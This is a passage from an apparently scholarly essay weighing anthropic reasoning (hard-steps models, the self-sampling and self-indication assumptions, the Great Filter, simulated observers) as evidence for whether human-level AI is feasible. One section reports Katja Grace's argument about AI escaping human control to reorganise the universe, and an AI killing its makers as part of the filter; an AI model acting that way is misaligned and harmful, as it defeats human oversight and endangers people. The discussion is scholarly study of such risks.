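They consider four transitions, which are the origins of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. In their main examples, life appears 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, and sex 1.2 billion years ago. Like Hanson, they assume that each transition has a constant chance per year of occurring once the previous one has occurred. They then calculate how probable the observed dates are for every combination of expected waiting times. To correct for the selection effect, they divide by the probability that all the transitions occur before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

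They give each factor of ten in time the same starting probability, from about the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years. The first figure in each cell of the table is the probability, before considering the dates, that a planet like Earth had better than the stated odds of completing the transitions in time. The second is the same probability after considering the dates.

| Transitions included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10^12 | Better than 1 in 10^24 |
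|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. When all four transitions are included, there is about an 89 per cent probability that the odds were worse than 1 in 10^24, so the paper suggests that we may well be the only civilization in the observable universe.

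How much to trust these figures depends on the upper limit of 10^19 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary. So they ask how low the limit would have to be to reverse the result. With three transitions, it would have to be about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had better than a 1 in 10 chance of evolving. They consider this limit unrealistically low, given how little anyone knows about the processes involved. Choosing it would mean assuming from the outset that no step was very hard.

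The pessimistic end of the range is also a choice. With a limit of 10^19 years for each transition, the probability of four transitions can't be lower than about 3 in 10^39. These assumptions therefore give Hard Intelligence, at 1 in 10^1000, a probability of zero, which no fossil evidence can change. The calculation is good evidence that intelligence doesn't evolve quickly and reliably through steps like these with constant chances, but it is no evidence for Hard Intelligence, which would make the human brain a fluke on a cosmic scale.

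Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the example of a protein 300 units long, which could fold in more than 10^285 ways, to show that enormous waiting times are at least conceivable. A random search for one particular fold would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, but there was no evolution before life began. The example is therefore most persuasive for the origin of life and less so for brains, which evolved under selection and could improve in stages.

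Better dates would not change the result much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that even evidence of complex cells 3 billion years ago would be compatible with an expected waiting time of more than a trillion years. Evidence that a transition had happened twice independently would change the result much more, which is also why convergent evolution is useful evidence. Multicellular life, for example, has arisen more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically improbable.

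In Inference's *a lonely universe*, a critical review of the paper, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver questions whether life on other planets needs to follow our route. According to a letter in reply, also in Inference, he seems to accept that humans were unlikely to have evolved on Earth by now, but sees no good reason to expect life elsewhere to go through the same transitions, and so no basis for an estimate about other planets. His point could help the evolutionary argument. The astronomer Carl Sagan had argued that if there are enough routes to intelligence, the total chance can be high even though each route is improbable.

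Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if some other route were much easier, most civilizations would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This use of SSA is reasonable against a single easy route, but it is less effective against a very large number of routes that are all as hard as ours, because most civilizations would then have a history as improbable as ours.

### Whether oxygen set the pace

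Carter dismissed short evolutionary times because he could think of no particular reason for intelligence to evolve late. Mills and colleagues, who study how Earth and its life developed together, think an obvious reason is that Earth was not fit for humans for most of its history. They think some earlier evolutionary steps also had to wait for the environment to change.

Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had practically none until the Great Oxidation Event, which was under way by 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level to live somewhere indefinitely. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of Earth's history so far had passed. A fire in the open needs even more, nearly 88 per cent of today's level, so low oxygen also delayed the point at which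 technology based on combustion was possible. Complex cells need very little oxygen, but even they probably could not have evolved before the Great Oxidation Event. The minimum for animals is controversial.

On this view, each evolutionary step might happen fairly soon after the environment allows it, and there might be no hard steps at all. Mills and colleagues offer their model as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted his. On their model, something like humans would be a probable result of Earth's development, though *Homo sapiens* in particular would not be inevitable.

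They still have to explain why several of the supposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. Their first explanation is that other instances may have vanished. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this event as unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium only about 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known living species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If it had lived and died out long ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognized it as a second case.

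The other explanation is that the first occurrence of a step can prevent a second. The earliest organisms to produce oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any later ones before they could become established, and the oxygen destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Our own species may have outcompeted its rivals in a similar way. These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of improbability, but they don't show that any particular step was probable.

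Some of the evidence for hard steps is also weaker than it looks. Mills and colleagues find that the five most popular candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) are separated by an average of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. They grant that this even spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible. But the model implies equal gaps only on average across many planets. On any one planet, the gaps between five randomly timed steps would usually vary more than these do, with a standard deviation not much smaller than the average gap.

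The harder problem for Mills and colleagues is that oxygen may only move Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. If a lack of oxygen held evolution back, we still need to explain why oxygen took about 4 billion years to build up, rather than 40 million or 400 billion. On some planets the process may be so slow that the star makes them uninhabitable first, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether Earth was fast, slow or typical. If the rise of oxygen was itself very unlikely in the time available, it would be a geological hard step in place of the biological ones.

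Critics of Carter's argument can reply that geology is easier to model than the odds of a biological innovation. Some models suggest that once photosynthesis had begun to produce oxygen, the later rise to modern levels was only a matter of time. Researchers could in principle calculate how long this rise usually takes, so they would not need to start with a range of many powers of ten. If such calculations gave a few billion years for most Earth-like planets, Carter's argument would be much weaker.

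Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a simple version of the idea. In their model, vertebrates could not reach land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land. The dates then fit fast rates much better, since both transitions came fairly soon after they became possible. But more than 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance, because their starting assumptions still allowed enormous waiting times, which no date can rule out.

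A late start may matter most for AI because it allows fewer hard steps in the evolution of large, intelligent land animals. If such steps became possible only 400 million years ago, their window is about 1.5 billion years, including the 1.1 billion still to come. With these figures, the earlier formula implies that 27 per cent of successful planets finish as early as Earth did if there is one hard step, 7 per cent if there are two and 2 per cent if there are three. Shulman and Bostrom likewise note that built-in delays, such as a wait for oxygen, tighten the limit on the number of hard steps.

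Astronomers may eventually be able to test both models. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. The hard-steps model could be tested on planets around red dwarfs, which are small, very common stars that can last about a trillion years. Because the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time t grows as tⁿ, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that such a planet, if it were as habitable as Earth, would be 10^4 to 10^10 times as likely to produce intelligence, depending on the number of steps. Since we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that red dwarfs are bad places for complex life. If those planets turned out to be as habitable as Earth, that would be evidence against either hard steps or the assumption that we are typical observers.

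### Luck that leaves the dates unchanged

All these calculations concern steps that have repeated chances to occur for as long as the planet is habitable. They don't cover *try-once* steps, which Mills and colleagues describe as succeeding or failing immediately, with no opportunity to recover. They give a planet's initial mass and distance from its star as possible examples. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a blog post on why the universe seems so empty, also distinguishes try-once steps from steps that come from repeated trials. A try-once step could have odds of 1 in 10^1000 without affecting the dates, because the planets that pass it do so at once and the others never have observers.

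Shulman and Bostrom describe a biological version that would matter more for AI. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on nearly every planet with animals, but that only a rare design can be extended to human-level intelligence. Whichever design comes first fills the available niches and prevents others from emerging. On almost all of these planets, brains would then never reach human level. The few planets where the rare design came first would have a history much like ours, with no long delay before the first nervous systems to suggest that luck was involved. We couldn't detect the luck by studying crows and octopuses either, since they inherited their neurons from the same ancestor as we did.

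AI researchers could reach a similar dead end if an early method attracted all the effort and then stopped improving. But unlike natural selection, they can deliberately give up a successful design and start again with a worse one that has more potential.

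## The Self-Indication Assumption as a defence of the argument

Someone who relies on SSA can't rule out that the first nervous systems had a lucky design. SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers in our situation exist, so it counts against such luck, which would make observers rare. It also counts against luck at any other stage, from the first cell to the step between apes and people.

### Odds of 10^1000 to 1

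Suppose that you consider Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely, and that *N* planets have life whichever is true. Under Non-hard Intelligence, roughly *N* planets produce observers like us. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 of them does. You multiply each starting probability by the number of such planets:

- Non-hard Intelligence: 1/2 × N
- Hard Intelligence: 1/2 × N × 10^-1000

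The odds are now about 10^1000 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom then imagine that all the other evidence favours Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion (10^24) to 1. This reduces the odds to 10^976 to 1, which barely changes an SIA user's confidence. They say an SIA user should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Those stakes are only 10^12 to 1, so the bet is extremely cautious given odds of 10^976 to 1.

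SIA also reverses the pessimistic result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. From four evolutionary transitions, they obtained a probability of 0.03 per cent that the odds of intelligence evolving were better than 1 in 100, and about 89 per cent that they were worse than 1 in 10^24. Under SIA, each probability must be multiplied by the corresponding chance that intelligence evolves, because that chance determines how many planets have observers. The first figure becomes at least 3 × 10^-6 and the second at most 9 × 10^-25, so the optimistic possibility is favoured by more than 10^18 to 1.

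The Self-Indication Assumption supports the premise that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, but not the premise about engineers. Even if they were certain of the first premise, the moderate in the earlier example could put the chance of AI no higher than 80 per cent, and the pessimist no higher than 5 per cent.

### Why evolution shouldn't be too fast

SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, more planets would have it, but it would have appeared this late on very few of them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years.

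The simple model from the discussion of Carter's argument shows how this works. Treat the evolution of intelligence as a single event with a constant chance per year, and let τ be the average wait. The share of planets on which it happens at about time *t* is then proportional to

(1/τ) × e^(−t/τ)

The first factor is small if evolution is slow, because intelligence rarely appears in any given year. The second is small if evolution is fast, because few planets still lack intelligence at time *t*. The product is largest when τ equals *t*. The table uses 4.4 billion years for *t*, counting from the first oceans.

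| Average wait for intelligence | Planets with our date, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|
| 100 million years | about 1 in 10^17 |
| 1 billion years | 15% |
| 4.4 billion years | 100% |
| 10 billion years | 77% |
| 100 billion years | 11% |
| 1 trillion years | 1% |
| 10^16 years | about 1 in 800,000 |

If the average wait for intelligence to evolve is 4.4 billion years, it would appear on about 71 per cent of planets that stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. That is easy enough for the evolutionary argument, which doesn't need intelligence to evolve quickly.

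The correction also changes Carter's conclusion. With the earlier starting range, which ran up to 10^16 years, SSA made it about 92 per cent probable that the average wait exceeds 10 billion years. Under SIA the probability is 36 per cent, and it hardly depends on where the range stops. Cutting the range off at 10^12 years lowers the SSA figure to 79 per cent but the SIA figure only to 35 per cent. SIA gives little weight to very long waits because they would leave so few planets with observers.

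Two further complications are the apparent emptiness of the galaxy and the possibility that most observers like us are simulated.

### Why some philosophers accept SIA

SIA became popular largely as an answer to the doomsday argument, which uses SSA to predict that humanity will die out fairly soon. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022), a philosophy thesis that defends SIA at length, gives an example. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics gives the early end a probability of 10 per cent. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, being among the first 200 billion is a thousand times more probable if the end is early. Learning that we are among them therefore raises the probability of an early end to about 99 per cent.

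SIA cancels this change. The longer future contains a thousand times as many people, so SIA gives it a thousand times as much weight at the start. Discovering that you live early removes that extra weight and returns you to 10 per cent. The physicist Ken Olum defends SIA partly for this reason. Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, reaches a similar result without treating SIA as an extra assumption. He argues that when we ordinarily estimate the risk of extinction, we already take for granted that we live now. If you forgot the date, you should shift towards longer histories, and when you remembered it, you should shift back.

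Avoiding the doomsday argument is an attraction of SIA, but it gives the evolutionary argument only indirect support. SIA's preference for large populations cancels the doomsday argument's shift toward small ones, which leaves you with the view you formed from the ordinary evidence, but nothing cancels that preference in the case of evolution. You can therefore welcome SIA's answer to the doomsday argument and still hesitate to accept odds of 10^1000 to 1 from the same rule.

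Carlsmith adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong to support the preference itself. God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. He then tosses a fair coin, and kills the nine in blue if it lands heads or the one in red if it lands tails. You are one of the ten, and you survive. Your chance of wearing red was 1 in 10 before the toss, and surviving doesn't change it, because people in either colour had an even chance of dying. The probability of heads is therefore also 1 in 10.

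Now suppose that God never creates the people he would have killed. On heads he makes one person in red, and on tails nine people in blue. SIA again gives heads a probability of 1 in 10, but SSA now gives it 1 in 2, although the people left at the end are the same in both versions. Carlsmith doubts that it should matter whether the others died or never lived.

If he is right, we can treat planets where intelligence never evolved like planets whose people all died. If a disaster struck every inhabited planet, the survivors would have good reason to think that more than a tiny fraction of people had survived. Similarly, we could infer from having evolved that evolution produces intelligence on more than a tiny fraction of planets. A critic can answer that the survivors existed before the disaster and were at risk from it, whereas we didn't exist before humans evolved.

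Chalmers wrote in 2012 that he was "fairly sympathetic" to SIA, because there will be many more intelligent beings if intelligence evolves easily.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two cosmological theories. The universe contains a trillion observers under the first theory and a trillion trillion under the second. The evidence is evenly balanced, and scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the second theory a trillion times as probable as the first. In a harsher version, the philosopher keeps betting on the second theory, even mortgaging her house to do so, while experiments keep favouring the first.

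Someone who uses SIA to dismiss Hard Intelligence is in this philosopher's position, with odds of 10^1000 to 1 instead of a trillion to 1. So anyone who thinks the philosopher is absurd should not rely on SIA to defend the evolutionary argument.

Carlsmith admits that this is a bad result for SIA, but argues that SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose that both theories put Earth at the centre of a finite sphere of space, but one sphere is larger and has more people in its outer regions. We know we are not in those regions, so SIA leaves the odds even. If SSA's reference class includes everyone, we would be a much smaller fraction of the people in the larger sphere, so a follower of SSA would bet heavily on the smaller one before anyone had run an experiment.

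He finds other consequences of SSA even stranger. In one example, you are the only person in existence and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You firmly resolve to create a trillion people unless the boulder swerves. If those people would belong to your reference class, SSA implies that you should be confident the boulder will swerve, since otherwise you would be an extraordinarily unusual member of the class.

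Carlsmith also doubts that a better theory would avoid the problem. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes a woman once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Many philosophers think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, as SIA implies. If the experimenter would wake her a trillion times on tails, the same reasoning makes tails a trillion times as probable as heads. Carlsmith hasn't found a good reason to accept the 1/3 answer but reject this one.

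These replies give stronger reasons to doubt SSA than to accept SIA, though they do make it hard to dismiss SIA for presumptuousness alone. A more practical reply is that nobody should be completely certain of SIA. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in SIA and 10 per cent confident in SSA, and the other evidence favours Hard Intelligence by 10^24 to 1. If you average the two answers using those weights, you are about 90 per cent confident in Non-hard Intelligence. That is about the same as your confidence in SIA, a disputed philosophical rule, so the figure of 10^976 has no practical effect.

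### Infinitely many observers

Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. An SIA user would then be certain that we live in such a world, though cosmologists don't know whether the universe is infinite. This is more extreme than the case of the philosopher in the story, who was betting on finite numbers.

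SIA is difficult to use at all if the cosmos is infinite. If an infinite cosmos has infinitely many planets with life, intelligence evolves on infinitely many of them, even at odds of 1 in 10^1000. You could then pair every planet with intelligent life under Hard Intelligence with one under Non-hard Intelligence, so "10^1000 times as many" has no obvious meaning, and the calculation used to defend the evolutionary argument no longer works. The extreme version of Hard Intelligence was a puzzle only because the cosmos might be infinite or vastly larger than what we can observe.

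One repair is to compare the density of observers in space. Non-hard Intelligence gives a density 10^1000 times as high, which restores the original odds. Carlsmith mentions this option but sees several problems with it. The density may never settle on a fixed value as the region considered grows. It can also change if the same people are rearranged in space, although this gives none of them new evidence about which world they are in.

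Defenders of SIA can reply that SSA has similar problems. SSA requires you to divide the number of people with your evidence by the number in your reference class, and this fraction is undefined if both numbers are infinite. If you know that you belong to some finite group, SSA may instead make you certain that the cosmos is finite. Carlsmith adds that infinities cause trouble for many otherwise attractive theories, including the standard theory of rational choice, so he doesn't reject SIA because of them. But he is unsure what SIA implies about the real world and recommends caution in applying it there. The evolutionary argument has to apply SIA to the real world, so Carlsmith supports the argument less than his preference for SIA over SSA might suggest.

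### Almost regardless of the evidence

Shulman calls the case from SIA "almost an a priori argument", one that hardly depends on observation. Evidence from crows, octopuses and fossil dates becomes nearly irrelevant to whether Hard Intelligence is true. An SIA user would need about 42 independent findings, each favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, to return to even odds.

A defender can answer that our existence is also an observation, which people overlook because they are so used to it. Carlsmith thinks people who ignore this kind of evidence risk missing something important. SIA users also don't disregard biology altogether, since the date of our arrival leads them to reject very fast evolution.

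Evidence can also outweigh SIA more easily when the rival hypothesis is moderate. If that hypothesis were that intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, SIA would count against it by only a million to 1, which strong biological evidence could overcome.

A harder objection to answer is that SIA can make a hypothesis probable simply because it includes enough people. Carlsmith imagines a gigantic number of hidden realms that overlap with ours, each full of people having exactly your experience. You would presumably give this a tiny starting probability, but someone can always increase the number of realms faster than you reduce the probability. He compares this to a problem in decision theory, in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an ever larger reward, so that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify paying. He hopes that the two problems will have similar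 solutions. Until someone finds one, people who use SIA have no principled way to let it settle the question about evolution but not the one about hidden realms.

### Conditioning on everything you know

The statistician Radford Neal proposes to do without both SSA and SIA. In his approach, you take all your evidence, including every memory and sensation, and ask how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that somebody has exactly that evidence. You don't treat yourself as a random sample from any group, so you don't need a reference class.

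This usually gives the same answers as SIA. Let ε be the minute chance that any given observer has exactly your memories and sensations. If there are *M* observers, the chance that at least one of them has your evidence is

1 − (1 − ε)^M

As long as M × ε is much smaller than 1, this is approximately M × ε. A hypothesis with twice as many observers therefore makes your evidence twice as probable, as under SIA. The late-arrival correction needs no separate step either, since the age of the Earth is part of your evidence.

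The approximation holds even in an enormous cosmos. If your memories contain a million bits of detail that could each have gone either way, ε is about 1 in 10^300,000. A cosmos large enough for a few civilizations to arise at odds of 1 in 10^1000 would still almost certainly contain no second copy of your evidence. In such a cosmos, Neal's method therefore favours Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 to 1 without any special assumption about observers, but using it is as presumptuous as the philosopher's reasoning in the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment.

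In an infinite cosmos with enough variety, however, the probability that somebody has exactly your evidence is 1, whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve. Your evidence therefore doesn't support the evolutionary argument, even if it includes evidence of convergent evolution. Carlsmith reports that Neal deals with this by ignoring worlds that contain exact duplicates of your evidence, and Carlsmith agrees with critics who find this unjustified. Neal's approach is thus a useful alternative for people who dislike SIA's assumptions, but it doesn't help those who worry about infinity.

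### Replacing belief with action

Shulman lists collective betting as another reason for accepting SIA. If everyone in God's Coin Toss bets on tails, a thousand people win when the coin lands tails and only ten lose when it lands heads.

Armstrong, who had earlier used the killing example to defend SIA, came to think that such bets are all we need. In his anthropic decision theory, you keep the probabilities you would have without considering your own existence, and choose the policy that would work best if everyone in your position followed it. Which policy is best depends on what you care about. The theory doesn't assign a probability to your being in one world or another.

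Suppose that every evolved civilization can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if Non-hard Intelligence is true. They all reason alike, so either all of them buy or none do. You give each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and want to know the highest price worth paying.

- If you care about the total winnings of all civilizations, you should pay almost a full dollar. A purchase benefits an enormous number of civilizations if Non-hard Intelligence is true, and costs hardly anyone anything if it is false.
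- If you care about the average winnings per civilization, you should pay at most 50 cents, because the number of civilizations makes no difference to the average.

The first buyer acts like a follower of SIA and the second like a follower of SSA, although they agree about all the facts. The Presumptuous Philosopher looks more reasonable on this view. She may bet on the larger universe because more people would share the winnings if she is right, without having to claim to know the result of the experiment.

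Armstrong's policy has to replace SIA, since combining them would count the same people twice. In God's Coin Toss, SIA already makes tails 100 times as probable as heads before you know your room number. If you also count the thousand people who would win with you on tails, against the ten who would lose with you on heads, you will accept odds of 10,000 to 1. Before the toss, you would have wanted everyone to accept no more than 100 to 1. Carlsmith discusses a similar mismatch in Sleeping Beauty, which he would correct by changing how people decide, without changing what they believe.

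He also objects that Armstrong leaves the original question unanswered. Someone who wonders whether the universe contains many civilizations usually wants to know what is true, not which bets to make. The objection matters here because the evolutionary argument concludes with a forecast, that engineers will build human-level AI before long. Armstrong gives people who care about the total good of all civilizations a reason to plan as if intelligence were easy to evolve, but no reason to believe that it was, so they still have to base their forecast on the biological evidence and on what engineers have built.

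## How simulated observers change the Self-Indication case

SIA favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, but if many planets had intelligent life, we might expect to see some sign of it. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson counts more than 10^20 visible stars that are billions of years old, none of which has produced a civilization that we can see spreading through space. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes any given star so unlikely to produce such a civilization. It may consist of one barrier or several, such as the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence, or a war that technological species tend to fight.

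The early filter consists of the barriers before our stage, and the late filter consists of those after it. Even a modest late filter would be bad news. If the whole filter is a factor of 10^20, and two of those twenty factors of ten lie ahead of us, our chance of spreading visibly through space is only 1 in 100.

### Why SIA places the filter ahead of us

Katja Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that, under SIA, most of the filter probably lies ahead of us. Her example, which Hanson explains in *Very Bad News*, has three possible worlds with three planets each. In the first world, the filter comes before life, and in the second, it comes between life and intelligence. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of these worlds. In the third, the filter comes just before space colonization, so all three planets reach our stage.

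If the three worlds start out equally probable, each has a probability of 1/3. SIA weights these probabilities by the number of planets at our stage in each world (1, 1 and 3), so the probability of the world with the late filter rises to 3/5.

The shift is small because this filter stops only two planets in three. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who gives just 0.1 per cent to explanations of the empty sky that let observers like us evolve reliably. Perhaps space travel is impossible, or advanced civilizations forbid newcomers to do anything easily detectable. Suppose that on these explanations intelligence arises around one star in a hundred, and that otherwise it arises around one in 10^24, or about once in the observable universe:

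- Common intelligence that doesn't visibly spread: 0.001 × 10^-2 = 10^-5
- Rare intelligence: 0.999 × 10^-24, or about 10^-24

The odds are now 10^19 to 1 in favour of the explanation that began with one chance in a thousand.

In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace finds that other rules besides SIA have this tendency. According to her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Neal's method gives much the same result. SSA does too if the reference class includes both us and similar people in the future, because a late filter would leave fewer of those people and so make our position less unusual. With other reference classes, SSA may imply little about the future.

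Hanson accepts SIA and wrote that Grace's argument had drastically raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction. Yet he thought nearly all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. That is hard to reconcile with odds like 10^19 to 1, so he evidently gave SIA much less than its full weight.

### Grace's argument against AI that spreads

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace applies the same reasoning to AI. Some people expect AI to escape human control within a century or so and reorganize the reachable universe to suit its own goals. No earlier civilization near enough to affect us can have produced such an AI, or our part of the universe would look different. If ours did, the whole filter would have to be behind us, and very few civilizations would ever have been in our position. SIA counts against this future by a factor equal to the extra early filter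 it requires.

Hanson reports a related point from Grace that doesn't need SIA. An AI that killed its makers and then expanded can't be the late filter that destroys other civilizations, because it would be as visible to us as makers who expanded themselves. An AI could still be part of the filter if it stayed at home after killing its makers.

This makes SIA less useful to the evolutionary argument. SIA supports the premise that intelligence evolves easily, but it also lowers the probability that we will build machines capable of crossing interstellar space. Pereira's version of SSA had a similar double effect. The objection applies less to human-level AI than to more powerful AI, since a machine can match a person's intelligence without being able to reach another star.

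Shulman and Bostrom grant that AI might be better than people at overcoming the barriers to interstellar travel, so the empty sky gives an SIA user some reason to doubt that AI can become that capable. They add that the strength of this reason depends on what else could explain the empty sky. If nothing can survive the journey between stars, for example, the sky will be empty however capable AI becomes.

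### Olson and Ord's expanding civilizations

An early reply, *SIA won't doom you*, objects that Grace's argument leaves out the date. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and the effect of a filter depends on how much time civilizations have had to get through it. Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) includes the date and still reaches a pessimistic result.

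In their model, civilizations at our stage appear at random places, at a rate γ. A share *q* of them go on to expand in all directions at speed *v*, a fraction of the speed of light, and take over every galaxy they reach. New civilizations like ours can then appear only in the space that remains. The number in our position, in an empty region 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is proportional to

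γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s)

where *s* is a constant that depends on the age of the universe and the history of planet formation. The second factor is the share of space that nobody has claimed. The speed is cubed because an expanding civilization fills a sphere, so doubling the speed multiplies its volume by eight.

If γ is very low, few civilizations ever reach our stage. If it is very high, expanding civilizations have already taken nearly all the space. The product is largest when γ equals 1 / (*q* × *v*³ × *s*), so a low speed or a low chance of expanding leaves room for more civilizations like ours. Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, and Olson and Ord treat each factor of ten as equally likely. Under SIA, adding up the results for every value of γ divides the starting probability of each speed by *v*³ and that of each value of *q* by *q*. The constant *s* drops out, so the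 result doesn't depend on our exact date.

Olson and Ord illustrate the effect on speed with two lectures. One expert convinces you that space travel close to the speed of light faces insurmountable difficulties, and another, equally convincing, describes the vast abilities of mature civilizations. You leave thinking that maximum speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light are equally likely. The ratio of the cubes of these speeds is 9³ = 729, which Olson and Ord round to about 1,000, so you should be 99.9 per cent confident in the lower speed.

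The effect on *q* is smaller but more troubling. If you were evenly divided between a 50 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, SIA would make the lower figure ten times as probable as the higher one, raising its probability from 50 to 91 per cent. Olson and Ord show that the same correction applies separately to every independent obstacle that all civilizations face, so it raises the risk of extinction as well as the chance that civilizations fail to expand for harmless reasons, such as a lack of interest.

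Astronomers could undo part of this. Low speeds go with a high γ, which implies many expanding civilizations whose light has reached us before they have. If a survey certain to detect all of these civilizations found none, it would exactly cancel the shift in the speed estimate. By the same formula, a survey that could detect only a tenth of them, and also found none, would cut the odds from 729 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1. No survey changes the estimate of *q*, which returns to its starting value only if we begin to expand, and that would be too late to help with planning.

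Olson and Ord treat the result about speed as a test of SIA. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop interstellar probes, aims for a fifth of the speed of light. They expect the project to run into frustrating difficulties if SIA is right, and easy success would count against both SIA and the gloomy estimate of *q*. But their count of observers includes only people on real planets.

### Adding simulated people to the count

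Shulman and Bostrom point out that Grace's argument assumes the old, empty galaxy we see is not simulated. If mature civilizations simulate people at our stage, most people who see such a galaxy may be inside a simulation. Observers like us would then be most numerous in a world where some civilizations get past every barrier and have the resources to run simulations.

Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, develops this reply. The post dates from 2021 and draws on interviews with Shulman, so it elaborates the 2012 argument and isn't independent support for it. Xu divides the filter into two stages:

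- *p*_develops is the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our level.
- *p*_expands is the chance that such a civilization spreads between galaxies.

The empty sky suggests that their product is very small. But estimates of how often life begins cover more than 200 orders of magnitude, and life could easily be rare enough to explain the empty sky, so the empty sky doesn't by itself suggest that *p*_expands is small.

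SIA changes this by favouring high values of *p*_develops. Xu considers a product of 10^-10, with *p*_develops initially equally likely to fall in each power of ten between 10^-10 and 1. SIA multiplies the probability of each value by the value itself, which raises the probability of the range from 0.1 to 1 from 10 to 90 per cent. This means a 90 per cent probability that more than one star in ten produces a civilization at our level and that fewer than one such civilization in a billion expands. Xu notes that the highest values would put other civilizations close enough for us to notice, so SIA instead favours the highest value that leaves our neighbourhood looking empty.

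Suppose that, per galaxy, an expanding civilization would create a trillion simulated people in our apparent situation for every real person in the late-filter world. Xu uses the trillion only as an illustration. SIA then multiplies the odds in favour of expansion and simulation by a trillion, so the result depends on the prior odds.

| Starting probability that civilizations expand and simulate people like us | Odds after applying SIA |
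|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about a billion to 1 in favour |
| 1 in a million | about a million to 1 in favour |
| 1 in a trillion | even |
| 1 in 10^15 | 1,000 to 1 against |

The starting probability has to account for everything that could prevent such populations from existing. Civilizations might all die out or lose interest in simulating their past, which are the first two options of the simulation argument. Or simulated people might not be conscious, in which case they wouldn't be observers and SIA wouldn't count them. Someone who strongly doubts that machines can be conscious ends up in one of the upper rows. If they are certain that machKines can't be, they give the hypothesis a probability of zero, which no factor can raise, and are left with Grace's conclusion.

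Even the last row may not support a doubter's position. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA also favours hypotheses on which the simulators have enormous resources. As in Carlsmith's problem of the hidden realms, even a small probability that future technology permits arbitrarily large amounts of computation can dominate the result.

Xu argues that people who accept Grace's argument can't consistently reject this one. They already give the number of observers more weight than the ordinary evidence about extinction and space travel, and the number of simulated observers could be far greater. A critic of SIA can accept this point and reject both arguments. Xu and Shulman examine what SIA implies without endorsing it, and prefer something closer to Armstrong's anthropic decision theory.

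Neal's method doesn't easily avoid the problem either. It gives results like SIA's only if nobody else has exactly your evidence. But Xu points out that the method then strongly favours worlds full of simulations, where many people would have the same evidence as you. Its conclusion therefore contradicts the assumption that nobody else shares your evidence.

The reversal also makes Olson and Ord's test harder to interpret. A civilization that expands faster can claim more resources and simulate more people, so an SIA user who counts simulated people has no reason to expect spacecraft to be slow.

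This is less encouraging for us than for the simulators. Simulating a civilization that fills a galaxy would take far more computing than simulating one planet, so most simulated civilizations may end before they spread. If we suppose that we are not simulated, simulated people are no longer among the people we might be, and Grace's argument applies to us as before. Someone who thinks their choices matter much more if they are not simulated may still want to plan for a late filter.

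### Where the preference for easy evolution levels off

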